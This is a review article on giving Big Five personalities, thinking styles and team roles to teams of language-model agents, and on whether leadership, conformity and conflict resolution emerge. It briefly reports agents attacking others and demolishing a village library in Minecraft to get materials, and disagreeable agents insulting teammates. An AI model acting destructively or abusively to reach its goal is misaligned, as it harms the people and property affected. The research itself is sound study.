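# Personality and Thinking Style in Teams of AI Agents, and Whether Leadership and Conflict Resolution Emerge

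## How agents are given personalities and how their group behaviour is measured

A team of AI agents is a group of language models that work on a shared task by sending one another text. Researchers began building many such teams in 2023. Some have since given the agents different personalities, such as stubborn or eager to please, to find out whether the group then behaves like a human team, including whether one member takes charge and whether members settle their disagreements or just drop them. This matters in practice because popular coding tools already split a job among several agents. It also interests social scientists, who can rerun the same team hundreds of times and read every message.

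### Agents and the ways of joining them

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model set up to act or speak as one member of a group, with its own instructions and memory. The instructions are in a system prompt, a passage the model receives before any messages. The memory is usually just the conversation so far. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs, and about four fifths of the designs ran all their agents on one underlying model. Agents in the same group therefore often differ only in a paragraph of instructions and the order in which they speak.

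Much of the research uses multi-agent debate, in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. The agents need not take opposite sides. In simultaneous debate, all the agents answer at once, then read the previous round's answers and revise at once. *ChatEval* (2023), an early system in which agents debated the quality of written answers, proposed this format to cancel out the effect of speaking order.

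In sequential debate the agents speak one after another, each seeing what came before. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, ran it with three agents for four rounds. Only the first of the twelve turns is independent, because the second agent has read one opinion before giving its own and the third has read two. Motger and colleagues found simultaneous and sequential debate about equally common (47% and 42% of designs) and noted that researchers who run sequential debates rarely control who goes first.

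Debate designs also differ in how they settle on an answer. Of the 97 with a defined method, 46% took a majority vote and 21% kept the agents talking until they all agreed or ran out of rounds. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that consensus improved performance on knowledge questions by 2.8%, while voting improved performance on reasoning problems by 13.2%.

A vote can also replace the debate altogether. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five agents answer questions from seven test sets, then compared the most common first answer with the result after two, three or five rounds of debate. Voting improved on a single agent's accuracy more than debate did. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% correct, the vote 76.9%, and the best of nine debate variants 73.8%. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

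Their explanation is a simple model of belief. An agent holds a weight for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. After each round it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. If α₁ is the weight on the correct answer and c₁ the number of agents who gave it, the new belief in the correct answer is

(α₁ + c₁) / Σₖ(αₖ + cₖ)

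Suppose every agent puts weight 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, a belief of 60% in the correct answer. Each agent reads five answers, including its own, and on average three are correct. Adding these counts to the weights gives 6 and 4, which is still 60%. Belief may rise or fall in a single debate, but the average across debates stays the same (a martingale, in probability theory). The model is idealised, because real agents read arguments as well as counts. It still suggests using the majority vote of the group's first-round answers as a baseline, and crediting discussion only when the group does better than that.

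In open discussion, agents don't choose from a fixed list of answers. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) had five agents develop research ideas together, three agents write a program, and a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. These tasks resemble office work more than a multiple-choice quiz does, but they are harder to score because someone has to decide what counts as a good research idea.

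### From the Big Five to a prompt

Most of the personality prompts discussed here start from the Big Five, the standard dimensions of human personality: openness (curiosity against conventionality), conscientiousness (organisation against carelessness), extraversion (sociability against reserve), agreeableness (cooperation against antagonism) and neuroticism (emotional volatility against stability). These dimensions are based on the idea that everyday language has words for the most important differences between people. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg listed 70 adjectives in opposed pairs, and statistical analysis of people's ratings on them recovers the five dimensions. For example, "silent" and "talkative" mark the two ends of extraversion, and "unkind" and "kind" mark those of agreeableness.

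Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, turned this list into a method for writing prompts. They matched the adjectives to 30 narrower facets of the five traits and had a trained psychometrician write new ones for facets that had none, which brought the total to 104 adjectives, or 52 pairs. Adjectives work well in prompts because a short string of them covers a lot of a trait, as *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) points out.

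To make a prompt, the researcher goes through four steps:

1. Choose a trait and an end of it, for example low agreeableness.
2. Take the adjectives that mark that end: unkind, uncooperative, selfish and so on.
3. Choose one of nine levels of intensity. For the pair unkind–kind these run: extremely unkind, very unkind, unkind, a bit unkind, neither unkind nor kind, a bit kind, kind, very kind, extremely kind.
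4. Put the resulting sentence into the agent's instructions, ahead of the task.

Keluskar and colleagues used seven adjective pairs per trait and mainly levels 2 and 8. Their low-agreeableness prompt begins "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and continues in the same way with distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic.

That character is rather nasty, and the prompt may convey plain hostility rather than low agreeableness. Keluskar and colleagues had the same worry and wrote a second version, which describes the agent as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus. Xu and colleagues' prompt lists all five traits, marks four of them neutral, and adds orders about behaviour. An agent with low agreeableness must "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". If that agent then keeps its answer, it has followed an order to do so, and the word "agreeableness"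 may have contributed little. Xu and colleagues also tried a shorter prompt without the orders, on one pair of models, and influence again moved towards the less agreeable side. Still, these three descriptions of low agreeableness are quite different, and results from one may not apply to the others.

### Personality, thinking style and role

Personality is only one of the things a researcher can assign, and the literature uses the words loosely. The distinctions are these:

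| Term | What it fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Temperament: how the agent tends to treat others and react to them | Low agreeableness |
| Thinking style | How the agent approaches a problem | Judging proposals, or inventing them |
| Thinking pattern | What the agent does in a given round | Debate (read and answer others) or reflection (review one's own answer) |
| Job role | The agent's function in the group | Moderator, tester, judge |
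| Persona | A wider identity, which may bundle several of these | A hospital doctor, an attacking chess player |

*ChatEval* mixes role with personality, filling a slot named "role description" with prompts it describes as "distinct personalities". Motger and colleagues more carefully separate an agent's function from its persona, and divide persona into background, personality and stance (the position an agent has to defend). But they also discuss the Six Thinking Hats, a method in which each participant thinks in one assigned mode such as caution or invention, alongside stubbornness and overconfidence, although the hats are thinking styles by the definitions above. *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents* (2023) separated personality from thinking style by making agents easy-going or overconfident and independently choosing debate or reflection for each round.

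Confusing personality with role makes it hard to tell why a team improved. If a team does better after one member becomes "the critic", the improvement could come from that agent's disagreeable temperament. It could equally come from having someone whose job is to look for mistakes, which a pleasant agent could also do. Motger and colleagues concluded that researchers have defined personality less consistently than stance and find its effects harder to isolate.

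### Do the prompts take?

There is good evidence that some models show consistent personalities on questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two personality questionnaires, one of 300 items and one of 44. They varied the wording around the questions and added short biographies ("My favorite food is mushroom ravioli") to simulate 1,250 respondents per model. Each model saw each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Models that had not been trained to follow instructions gave unreliable answers. Scores on the two questionnaires had zero correlation for the base version of Llama 2 70B, compared with a correlation of 0.90 for GPT-4o.

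The team then added the adjective prompts. In eleven of the twelve models they tested this way, the requested trait level and the questionnaire score had an average correlation of at least 0.80. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest model's typical score moved by 3.67 points between the lowest and highest settings. The prompts controlled scores less well when they set all five traits at once, though the best models still shifted each trait by at least 2.5 points on average.

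A model that has just read a description of its personality can easily answer a questionnaire to match, so the researchers also had four models write social media posts and rated the posts with separate software. The requested and rated levels of a trait correlated at 0.68 to 0.82, depending on the model. Agents told to be extremely neurotic often used the words "hate", "depressed" and "stressed". Questionnaire scores and post ratings correlated at 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The higher figure probably doesn't mean that models have firmer characters than people, because one short prompt produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts, whereas a person's posts have many other causes. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

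Each post was written in a single turn with no other agent replying, a limitation that Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge. For a trait to change what a team achieves, the agent must act differently as well as sound different, the other agents must respond to it, and their response must affect the task. Xu and colleagues treat their prompts as ways of configuring behaviour and do not claim to test stable, human-like traits.

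### Conformity, groupthink and leadership

Researchers describe these groups' behaviour with terms from social psychology, such as conformity, which means changing one's answer to match others'. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people who could plainly see which of three lines matched a fourth sometimes named the wrong one because everybody before them had. People conform partly to fit in and partly because they take other people's answers as evidence. When an agent changes its answer to match the others, an experimenter normally sees only the change and not the reason for it. The change can be desirable, since debate is meant to let agents abandon a wrong answer after reading a better one.

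Groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularized in the 1970s, occurs when a group's wish to agree keeps it from looking for flaws and alternatives. Quick agreement alone does not prove groupthink. Five agents running on the same model may agree immediately because each would have given the same answer alone.

A leader in a group of agents can be appointed, elected or emergent. The group's designer chooses an appointed leader, such as the moderator or similar agent that Motger and colleagues found managing the debate in 17% of designs. The members vote for an elected leader. An emergent leader comes to direct the group without being appointed or elected. These kinds can be hard to tell apart in practice. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called S-Agents in which agents make themselves leaders or subordinates, but the system's designers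 supplied the tree-shaped organisation that contains those positions. An agent can also shape the outcome without leading the group, for example if the others simply copy whoever spoke first.

### Four outcomes to keep apart

A debate from Xu and colleagues shows the different things that one can measure. The question asked what engineers go by when they choose the profile of a key, the small metal piece that locks a wheel to a shaft. Asked alone, the stronger of two models correctly answered the diameter of the shaft, while the weaker one chose the thickness of the key. In the debate, two agents on the weaker model spoke first and said thickness. The stronger agent then agreed with them, and the group finished with the wrong answer. In another run, the stronger agent had a low-agreeableness prompt. It held to shaft diameter and objected that the others had mistaken a consequence for the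 cause, and both switched to its answer in the next round.

Wording changed, for a start: an objection replaced a polite echo. Keluskar and colleagues measure wording by having a model sort what agents write into questions (Q), disagreements (D), suggestions (S) and acknowledgements (A), a simplified form of a scheme that the sociologist Robert Bales devised for human groups in 1950. They then compute the share that keeps the discussion open:

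φ = (Q + D + S) / (Q + D + S + A)

At φ = 0.93, only 7% of these acts accept something a teammate said. A judge from a different model family mostly agreed with the labels, including 94% of the time on disagreements. But φ rises with both suggestions and objections, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean the agents are quarrelling.

Individual decisions also changed, since the stronger agent kept an answer it had previously given up. In bargaining, the equivalent decision is whether to accept an offer. Tone is a poor guide to that decision because an agent can complain at length and still accept.

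Xu and colleagues measure how much each side influences the group's answer. They count only the questions on which the strong and weak sides gave different answers when working alone and the group ended with one of those two answers. About 45% of questions qualified. The strong side's influence is the percentage of these questions on which the group ended with its answer, and the weak side's is the remaining percentage.

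Researchers measure group success by the percentage of correct final answers, the number of project milestones reached, or whether a buyer and seller struck a deal. In the debate about the key, the stubborn agent's influence helped the group because that agent happened to be right. If it had been wrong, its stubbornness could have spread the error. Xu and colleagues found that one combination of prompts gave the strong agent more influence than another combination did, but left the group slightly less accurate.

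There are three competing views of what shapes these outcomes. The first is that distinct personalities and thinking styles make agents work like a human team, in which leaders, conformists and disputes emerge without being scripted. The second is that personality prompts change how agents talk more than what they achieve. The third is that the procedure, including speaking order, determines who leads, regardless of the agents' personalities.

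## The view that distinct personalities and thinking styles make agents work like a human team

Copies of one model given the same instructions and the same question tend to make the same mistakes, so extra copies add little. People who hold this view think the remedy is to give each copy a different personality or thinking style. They argue that an inventive agent and a sceptical one will notice different things, and can divide the work and cover for each other's weaknesses. Over a longer conversation, the agents may also take on social roles, with one pushing the group along and another settling a disagreement.

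Part of the argument comes from research on people. *Agents with Feelings?* (2026), a paper on teams of software-writing agents, starts from evidence that the mix of personalities in a human team affects its performance. Duan and colleagues (2025) linked Big Five profiles to performance in multi-agent debate, though Keluskar and colleagues object that such studies do not separate changes in communication from changes in outcome. The view is that differences between team members should produce coordination that identical members lack, and it does not require agents to have minds like ours.

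### Helpers, conformists and vandals in Minecraft

Much of the view's early vocabulary comes from *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), a system that runs a group of agents through a loop. A recruiting agent reads the goal and writes descriptions of the experts needed to reach it. Agents with those descriptions discuss what to do and carry out their decision, and an evaluator compares the result with the goal. If the result falls short, the recruiter can change who is in the group, and the loop starts again.

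The researchers had small groups craft objects in the video game Minecraft and described three kinds of behaviour:

- **Volunteer behaviour.** Alice planned to collect sugar cane for making paper while Bob waited. Bob suggested that they both collect it. In another case, two agents that had finished their own tasks offered to help Charlie find leather.
- **Conformity behaviour.** Charlie began making things nobody needed. Alice and Bob criticised this, and Charlie admitted the mistake and went back to the task.
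- **Destructive behaviour.** An agent that needed materials attacked other agents, or demolished a village library, instead of gathering them.

Chen and colleagues identified these behaviours by examining the agents' decision-making and categorising what they found. They gave examples of each category but did not count how often it occurred or run the same tasks with undifferentiated agents. Bob's offer might therefore be just sensible planning by an agent that shares Alice's goal. Charlie's case also differs from the conformity in Asch's experiments, since Charlie was off task and accepted a correction.

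The survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) still adopted all three categories and presented them as behaviours that reflect phenomena in human society. The few game excerpts behind the categories are weak evidence for that claim.

### A leader and a mediator in a simulated office

Huang, Zhang and colleagues make the bolder claim in *ChatAgents* that leadership and conflict mediation arose spontaneously among their agents. Five agents running on GPT-4o had a simulated half-hour meeting to plan a team-building outing. For each agent's character, the researchers randomly picked one end of each Big Five dimension and had a model expand the result into ten descriptions of how that character thinks and talks.

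The meeting had no fixed speaking order. After each message, every agent decided whether to try to speak next. Those that did drew a random thinking time from a distribution set for their character, and the one with the shortest time spoke. This makes the conversation livelier than a debate with fixed turns, but the designers partly decided who would talk most when they set the distributions.

The leader was Eva, a secretary. While the others were discussing which fruit to bring, Eva moved the conversation on to the date and urged them to hurry. However, only Eva's instructions included the goal of finding out the time, place, format and content of the outing. In a run that Huang and colleagues tabulated, Eva called up a summary of progress towards its goals 60 times, while the others did so between 4 and 35 times. The assigned goal explains Eva's behaviour at least as well as an extroverted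 or conscientious personality does.

The mediation is even weaker evidence. Bob worried about safety and wanted an indoor climbing wall, while Cindy wanted to be in the countryside. Cindy then proposed a gentle walking route. Since Cindy was a party to the disagreement, this was a compromise offer, not third-party mediation. Cindy's assigned traits also included "antagonistic". When GPT-4o filled in a personality questionnaire based on the transcripts, the antagonistic characters still averaged 3.90 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with 4.85 for the agreeable ones. The compromise may have come more from the underlying model's politeness than from Cindy's assigned traits.

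Huang and colleagues ran the meeting five times with the same characters and chose cases they considered representative. They measured speaking turns and trait scores, but they illustrated leadership and mediation only with excerpts and did not count how often either occurred. They also did not repeat the meeting without the personalities.

### Measuring whether a group is more than its members

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers the most careful evidence for this view because it measures coordination directly. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden number. They cannot see one another's guesses and do not know how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

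Suppose the hidden number is 127. If all ten agents reason alike, they all guess the same number and the total is always a multiple of ten. The group can swing indefinitely between guessing 12 each, which gives 120, and 13 each, which gives 130. To succeed, it needs something like three agents guessing 12 and seven guessing 13, so the agents have to differ in complementary ways. Earlier research found that human groups manage this reliably by settling into specialised roles.

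Riedl ran 200 groups on GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions:

- **Plain.** Each agent gets the rules and some advice to guess the midpoint of the range that remains.
- **Persona.** Each agent also gets a paragraph about who it is. One is Andrej, a systematic Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- **Persona plus thinking about others.** Each agent keeps its persona and also gets an instruction to consider, as a secondary approach, what others might guess and to adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

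The main measure is synergy, meaning information that two sources provide only in combination. Imagine that two agents each toss a coin to choose between a high guess and a low one, and that the next result depends on whether their choices matched. Knowing one agent's choice leaves the result at 50:50. Knowing both settles it. The pair therefore carries one bit of information about the result, and all of it is synergy. Now imagine that the two always make the same choice and the result simply follows it. Either agent alone would be enough to predict the result, so the one bit is redundancy. In general, the information that two agents' current guesses X₁ and X₂ carry about some later event T splits into four parts:

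I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

U₁ and U₂ are what each agent alone contributes, R is redundancy and S is synergy. In the coin example this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1. Riedl calculated S for every pair of agents, using the pair's next guesses as T, and took the median as the group's score. Short runs of guesses can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled versions of the same data.

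The pooled tests showed signs of synergy in all three conditions, which counts slightly against the view because agents in the plain condition had identical instructions. Among individual groups, pairwise synergy clearly exceeded the level in the shuffled data in 37% of groups in the plain condition, 44% with personas and only 18% when agents also had to think about others.

Riedl's case for the third condition rests mainly on a different measure, how much information any three agents' guesses jointly provide about the group's next error. This was around zero in the plain and persona conditions and clearly positive in the third. Agents with personas also differed more consistently from one another, with some habitually guessing higher than others. The added instruction made these differences more consistent still. One agent justified its guess by its experience of "corraling cattle or wrangling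 numbers". There is reasonable evidence that the prompts made agents more distinct and, with the added instruction, better aligned, but whether they increased synergy depends on the test.

They did not make GPT-4.1 groups significantly more successful. Riedl then ran 100 groups per condition on each of four other models, with these success rates:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona plus thinking about others |
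|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Each figure comes from 100 groups, so a gap of six points could easily be chance. The gains of 15 points for Gemini and 20 for Qwen3 are less likely to be. Telling agents to think about others then lowered success in three of the four models, though only slightly for Gemini. Qwen3 agents saw that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, could not reconcile the two, and reasoned in circles. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves re-evaluating it more than once.

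Across the GPT-4.1 groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the two together did. Riedl compares this with research on human teams, which do well when members contribute different things towards a shared aim. The comparison is fair but limited to the structure of the group's guesses, and Riedl declines to attribute human-like cognition to the agents.

Each group drew its ten personas from the same pool of 20, so Riedl could check whether particular personas mattered. An appendix reports that neither the particular personas nor the group's diversity, as rated by another language model, made a detectable difference to success, speed or synergy. Riedl concludes that having personas at all is what matters, because they give agents something to differ around. The diversity result is limited, since random draws from one pool produced groups of similar diversity and none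 in which everyone had the same persona. Even so, it suggests that a detail like Andrej's love of classical music served mainly to distinguish him from the other agents.

### Assigning thinking styles

Thinking styles may be a better candidate than personality because they relate directly to how an agent tackles a problem. The psychologist Robert Sternberg described thinking styles as preferred ways of using one's abilities, rather than abilities themselves, and named three of them after the branches of government. People with a legislative style prefer to invent, those with an executive style prefer to carry out plans, and those with a judicial style prefer to evaluate. Styles also differ in other ways, such as whether a person prefers the broad picture or the details.

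In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025), Shang, Liu and colleagues used these styles in a system called CoThinker. They start from cognitive load theory, which holds that people perform badly when a task demands more working memory than they have. They treat the limits of a language model's attention as analogous, and divide the task so that each agent focuses on one aspect of it.

An orchestrating model receives the task and a basic style, for example legislative with a preference for the big picture. It writes one or two sentences adapting that style to the task, and an agent keeps them in its instructions from start to finish. By default, six agents answer and then revise twice. In each revision, every agent reads three other agents' answers, chosen mostly for similarity to its own. It also reads a shared summary of who has contributed what and which points remain open. A final step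 combines everything into one answer.

On LiveBench, a collection of difficult questions with objective answers, CoThinker raised the mathematics score of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 60.9 to 75.3 and its language score from 37.4 to 52.6. The model's score for following instructions fell from 84.4 to 81.8. Across three Gemini models and five kinds of task, CoThinker significantly beat single-agent methods in 13 of 15 comparisons and lost the other two, both on following instructions. Shang and colleagues had expected this pattern, because dividing labour helps only when a task involves enough work to divide.

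Shang and colleagues also removed the styles while keeping the shared summary and the selection of messages. On a subset of the mathematics questions, all three models they tried scored higher with the styles than without them: 81.9 versus 69.8 for Qwen3-30B, 56.0 versus 49.0 for GPT-5 Nano, and 57.2 versus 48.2 for GPT-OSS-20B. This is the best evidence in these studies that the text assigning a style helps, but it covers only one subject, and they report no margins of error.

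### Assigning team roles

The management researcher Meredith Belbin argued that successful teams contain a balance of nine roles. *TeamLLM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents four of them. The Plant proposes unconventional ideas, the Monitor Evaluator checks their logic, the Implementer asks whether they would work in practice, and the Co-ordinator introduces each step and writes the team's answer. The agents begin by greeting one another and introducing their roles.

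The task was to read a scenario about the future, on a topic such as biosecurity, and work through six steps from listing problems to writing an action plan. Trained human raters, who didn't know which model had written each answer, scored the answers out of 186 points. The average score rose for all ten models, and significantly for seven. GPT-4o gained the most, going from 105.9 to 128.6, while GPT-5 went from 130.1 to 142.8. Much of the improvement was in detail and originality. For instance, GPT-4o's originality score for listing problems rose from 1.85 to 5.5 out of 16.

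Wang and colleagues then removed the roles without changing the number of agents. Scores fell but stayed above those of a single model, which suggests that the roles and the four-agent procedure both contributed to the gain.

It is less clear whether human-like character explains much of the gain. A Belbin role describes how a person tends to behave in a team, but in TeamLLM it is closer to a job description. The Plant is instructed to "generate as many creative ideas as possible", and the Monitor Evaluator is instructed to assess those ideas. No agent develops its role over time, and the Co-ordinator leads because the designers appointed it. The Plant also ran at a higher temperature than either its critics or the single model used for comparison. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random, which may account for some of the extra originality in the main comparison.

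### Whether extra computation or instructions explain the gains

A sceptic can accept all these gains and still deny that personality contributed to them. Teams use more computation than single agents, and their members get longer instructions, which often include useful advice about the task.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, CoThinker produced about 13,600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and made about 25 model calls per question, while a single agent produced 660 tokens in one call. The extra computation certainly matters, so beating the single agent shows little about thinking styles.

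Ordinary multi-agent debate is a fairer comparison, at about 14,100 tokens and 18 calls, and CoThinker significantly beat it on three of the five kinds of task. Shang and colleagues also tried a version of debate in which agents start with different reasoning methods, such as working step by step or first considering a more general question. CoThinker's average scores were higher than this version's on four kinds of task, but not significantly, and lower on following instructions. Giving agents different methods may be nearly as good as giving them different styles.

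As a control in *AgentVerse*, Chen and colleagues ran their system with only one agent making the decisions, while keeping the recruiter and the evaluator. On a programming test, GPT-4 scored 83.5% when simply reasoning step by step, 87.2% in this solo version and 89.0% with a group, so about two thirds of the improvement came without group discussion. On mathematics, the solo version did slightly better than the group, at 96.0% against 95.2%.

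With the weaker GPT-3.5, discussion also caused roughly a tenth of the mathematics errors, because an agent with the right answer accepted another's mistaken feedback. The group's most impressive result was on ten tasks that required several tools, of which it completed nine and a single agent completed three. But the single agent had no evaluator to send unfinished work back, and in most of its failures it stopped before meeting all the requirements.

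Computation cannot be the whole explanation, though. Scores fell when Wang and colleagues removed the roles but kept the number of agents constant, and when Shang and colleagues removed the styles but kept the rest of their system.

A more serious problem is that the instructions may help because they are good advice for the task. CoThinker's orchestrating model reads the task and adapts each style to be as useful for it as possible. An instruction to look for a general pattern before calculating would count as a thinking style, but it is also decent advice for a mathematics problem and might help just as much if all six agents received it. Shang and colleagues did not report testing this with a team of six agents given the same adapted style. *TeamLLM* has the same gap because its comparison removes the temperament and the job together.

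*Agents with Feelings?* asks more directly how teams whose members share one profile differ from teams with mixed profiles. Both kinds of team have personality descriptions in their instructions, so the teams vary only in how much their members differ. Riedl's game would also need a group whose agents have different names but no described character, and another whose agents must think about others but have no personas. If names alone worked as well as personas, that would support the idea that agents need to be different, but not that they need personalities.

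## The view that personality prompts change how agents talk more than what they achieve

People who hold the second view think that personality prompts mostly change how agents talk rather than what they achieve. A model can easily change its tone and nothing else, so a curt reply and a friendly one may contain the same answer, code or price.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a similar pattern in models working alone. They gave 12 models an agreeable persona, then examined how the models described themselves in a questionnaire and how readily they gave way to somebody else. To test the latter, they had each model answer a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion. The questionnaire answers clearly revealed which models had the persona, but how readily the models gave way revealed it only weakly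 or not at all, depending on the wording of the persona prompt.

The evidence is more mixed for teams than for one model answering one user. The main study, by Keluskar and colleagues, supports a narrower version of this view. A disagreeable prompt changed the conversation in all four models they tested, but whether it changed the outcome depended on the task and the model.

### One trait, three tasks

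The four models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1. In the main experiments every member of a team got the same prompt: high agreeableness, low agreeableness, or no personality at all, which served as the baseline. The teams worked on the coding, research and bargaining tasks mentioned earlier:

- **Coding.** The program is a cooperative computer game. One agent creates the code, one revises it and one optimises it, all in a shared file. There were only five of these tasks.
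- **Research.** The five agents start from a written introduction to a topic. There were 15 tasks and 30 runs per model and condition.
- **Bargaining.** The buyer and the seller of a consumer product can make offers, accept them or walk away. There were 50 tasks and 100 runs per model and condition. Grok-3 never reached a deal under any prompt, so only the other three models are informative.

The outcome in coding and research was the number of milestones a team reached. Milestones come from the benchmark that supplied the tasks, *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), and are loosely defined on purpose. In a research task, a team might earn one by answering five key questions about its proposal or by improving an earlier set of answers. A language model monitors the work and records each milestone it detects.

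A milestone count therefore measures visible progress, and a team with few milestones could still have had one very good idea. Zhu and colleagues score the quality of the final output separately. Keluskar and colleagues report quality scores for the code but only milestones for the research, so "worse research" here means less logged progress.

### What happened to the conversation

Teams can reach the same φ, the share of acts that keep a discussion open, in quite different ways, so Keluskar and colleagues add a second measure, the share of those open acts that are disagreements:

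δ = D / (Q + D + S)

As an invented example, suppose one team produces 10 questions, 45 disagreements, 38 suggestions and 7 acknowledgements. Its φ is 93/100 = 0.93 and its δ is 45/93 = 0.48. Another team produces 13 questions, 10 disagreements, 70 suggestions and 7 acknowledgements. Its φ is also 0.93, but its δ is 10/93 = 0.11. About half of the first team's open acts are disagreements, while the second team mostly makes suggestions that nobody takes up.

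Both patterns occurred. These are the results for the coding teams:

| Model | φ, baseline | φ, high agreeableness | φ, low agreeableness | Disagreements as share of all acts, baseline → low | Hostile segments, baseline → low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 2% → 51% | 11.6% → 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0% → 45% | 0% → 0% |
| Grok-3 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0% → 51% | 0% → 34.5% |
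| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 3% → 10% | 6.0% → 10.2% |

Only the Claude and Grok-3 agents clearly turned hostile. One Claude agent opened a message to a teammate with "Listen up, you incompetent fool." GPT-4o agents disagreed almost as often but without any hostile language, typically by doubting that a teammate's code would meet the project's standards. DeepSeek agents wrote 24% less than usual and mostly made curt suggestions.

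Keluskar and colleagues also tested high and low levels of conscientiousness and openness on the coding tasks. Neither trait led to conversations as heavy in disagreement as those produced by low agreeableness. They conclude that agreeableness is the only Big Five trait with this effect, which goes a little too far because they did not test extraversion or neuroticism.

### What the teams achieved

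The table below gives milestones for coding and research, and the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. The last column gives results for a milder description of low agreeableness, discussed later.

| Task | Model | Baseline | Low agreeableness | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Coding | GPT-4o | 10.9 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Coding | Grok-3 | 14.4 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
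| Coding | DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Research | Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Research | GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Research | Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Research | DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Bargaining | Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% or 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| Bargaining | DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% |

Keluskar and colleagues report two baselines inconsistently, without explaining why. Claude's bargaining baseline is 40% in one table and 31% in another, and DeepSeek's coding baseline is 10.7 in one and 12.06 in another. Claude's deals fall to zero from either baseline, but DeepSeek's loss in coding could be 18% or 27%, depending on which figure is right.

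This view is wrong about two of these three tasks, where a personality prompt can change what a team achieves, at least for the worse. GPT-4o teams lost two thirds of their research milestones and nearly all of their deals. Grok-3 and DeepSeek teams also lost a large part of their research milestones, and only Claude teams avoided a large loss in research.

Coding fits this view better, since only Grok-3's drop was statistically significant. But with five tasks, the study could easily have missed a real loss. The estimated loss for GPT-4o was 0.51 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval running from a gain of 0.35 to a loss of 1.46, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. The lack of a significant drop in three of the models therefore doesn't show that they had no loss.

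The scores for code quality are even less reassuring. A judge rated the code from 1 to 5, and no model's code scored significantly lower with disagreeable agents. However, GPT-4o's baseline code had scored 1.00 on overall quality in every run, so its score could not fall. The other models' baselines were also low, ranging from 1.20 to 1.73. Teams built on stronger models, which write code that mostly works, would better test whether disagreeable agents can lower its quality.

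In bargaining, the prompt affected one decision, whether to accept a deal. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents changed their opening offer in 90% of runs, close to the baseline of 95%, but then declined to close. To check whether this was just refusal, Keluskar and colleagues told other agents, with no personality, to keep making proposals but never accept. GPT-4o agents with that instruction changed their offers in 63% of runs, and Claude agents never did. Disagreeable Claude agents changed theirs in 36%. Low agreeableness therefore doesn't have the same effect as an order to refuse, although it leads to almost the same agreement rate.

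This isn't clearly a failure, because a buyer who won't pay $50 for a replacement remote control may be acting sensibly. Both sides always had the same personality, so the agreement rate doesn't show what price a stubborn agent would have got from a softer opponent.

### Whether code protects a team from bad manners

Keluskar and colleagues explain the difference between tasks by what the team has to produce. Code must satisfy formal rules, such as the syntax of the programming language, so agents can keep adding functions even while they insult each other. Research ideas have no such rules. They take shape in the discussion, so if no agent accepts another's proposal, the team never settles on a direction. Deals are even more vulnerable to hostility, because one agent must accept the other's offer.

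This is plausible, but the tasks differ in other ways too. The coding teams had three members and a shared file, while the research teams had five members and relied on discussion. Perhaps the shared file keeps personality prompts from harming the work, and the formal rules matter little. Giving research teams a shared document with no fixed format, and then one with a strict template, would test this. Two results also don't fit the explanation, since Claude's research held up without formal constraints and Grok-3's coding suffered despite them.

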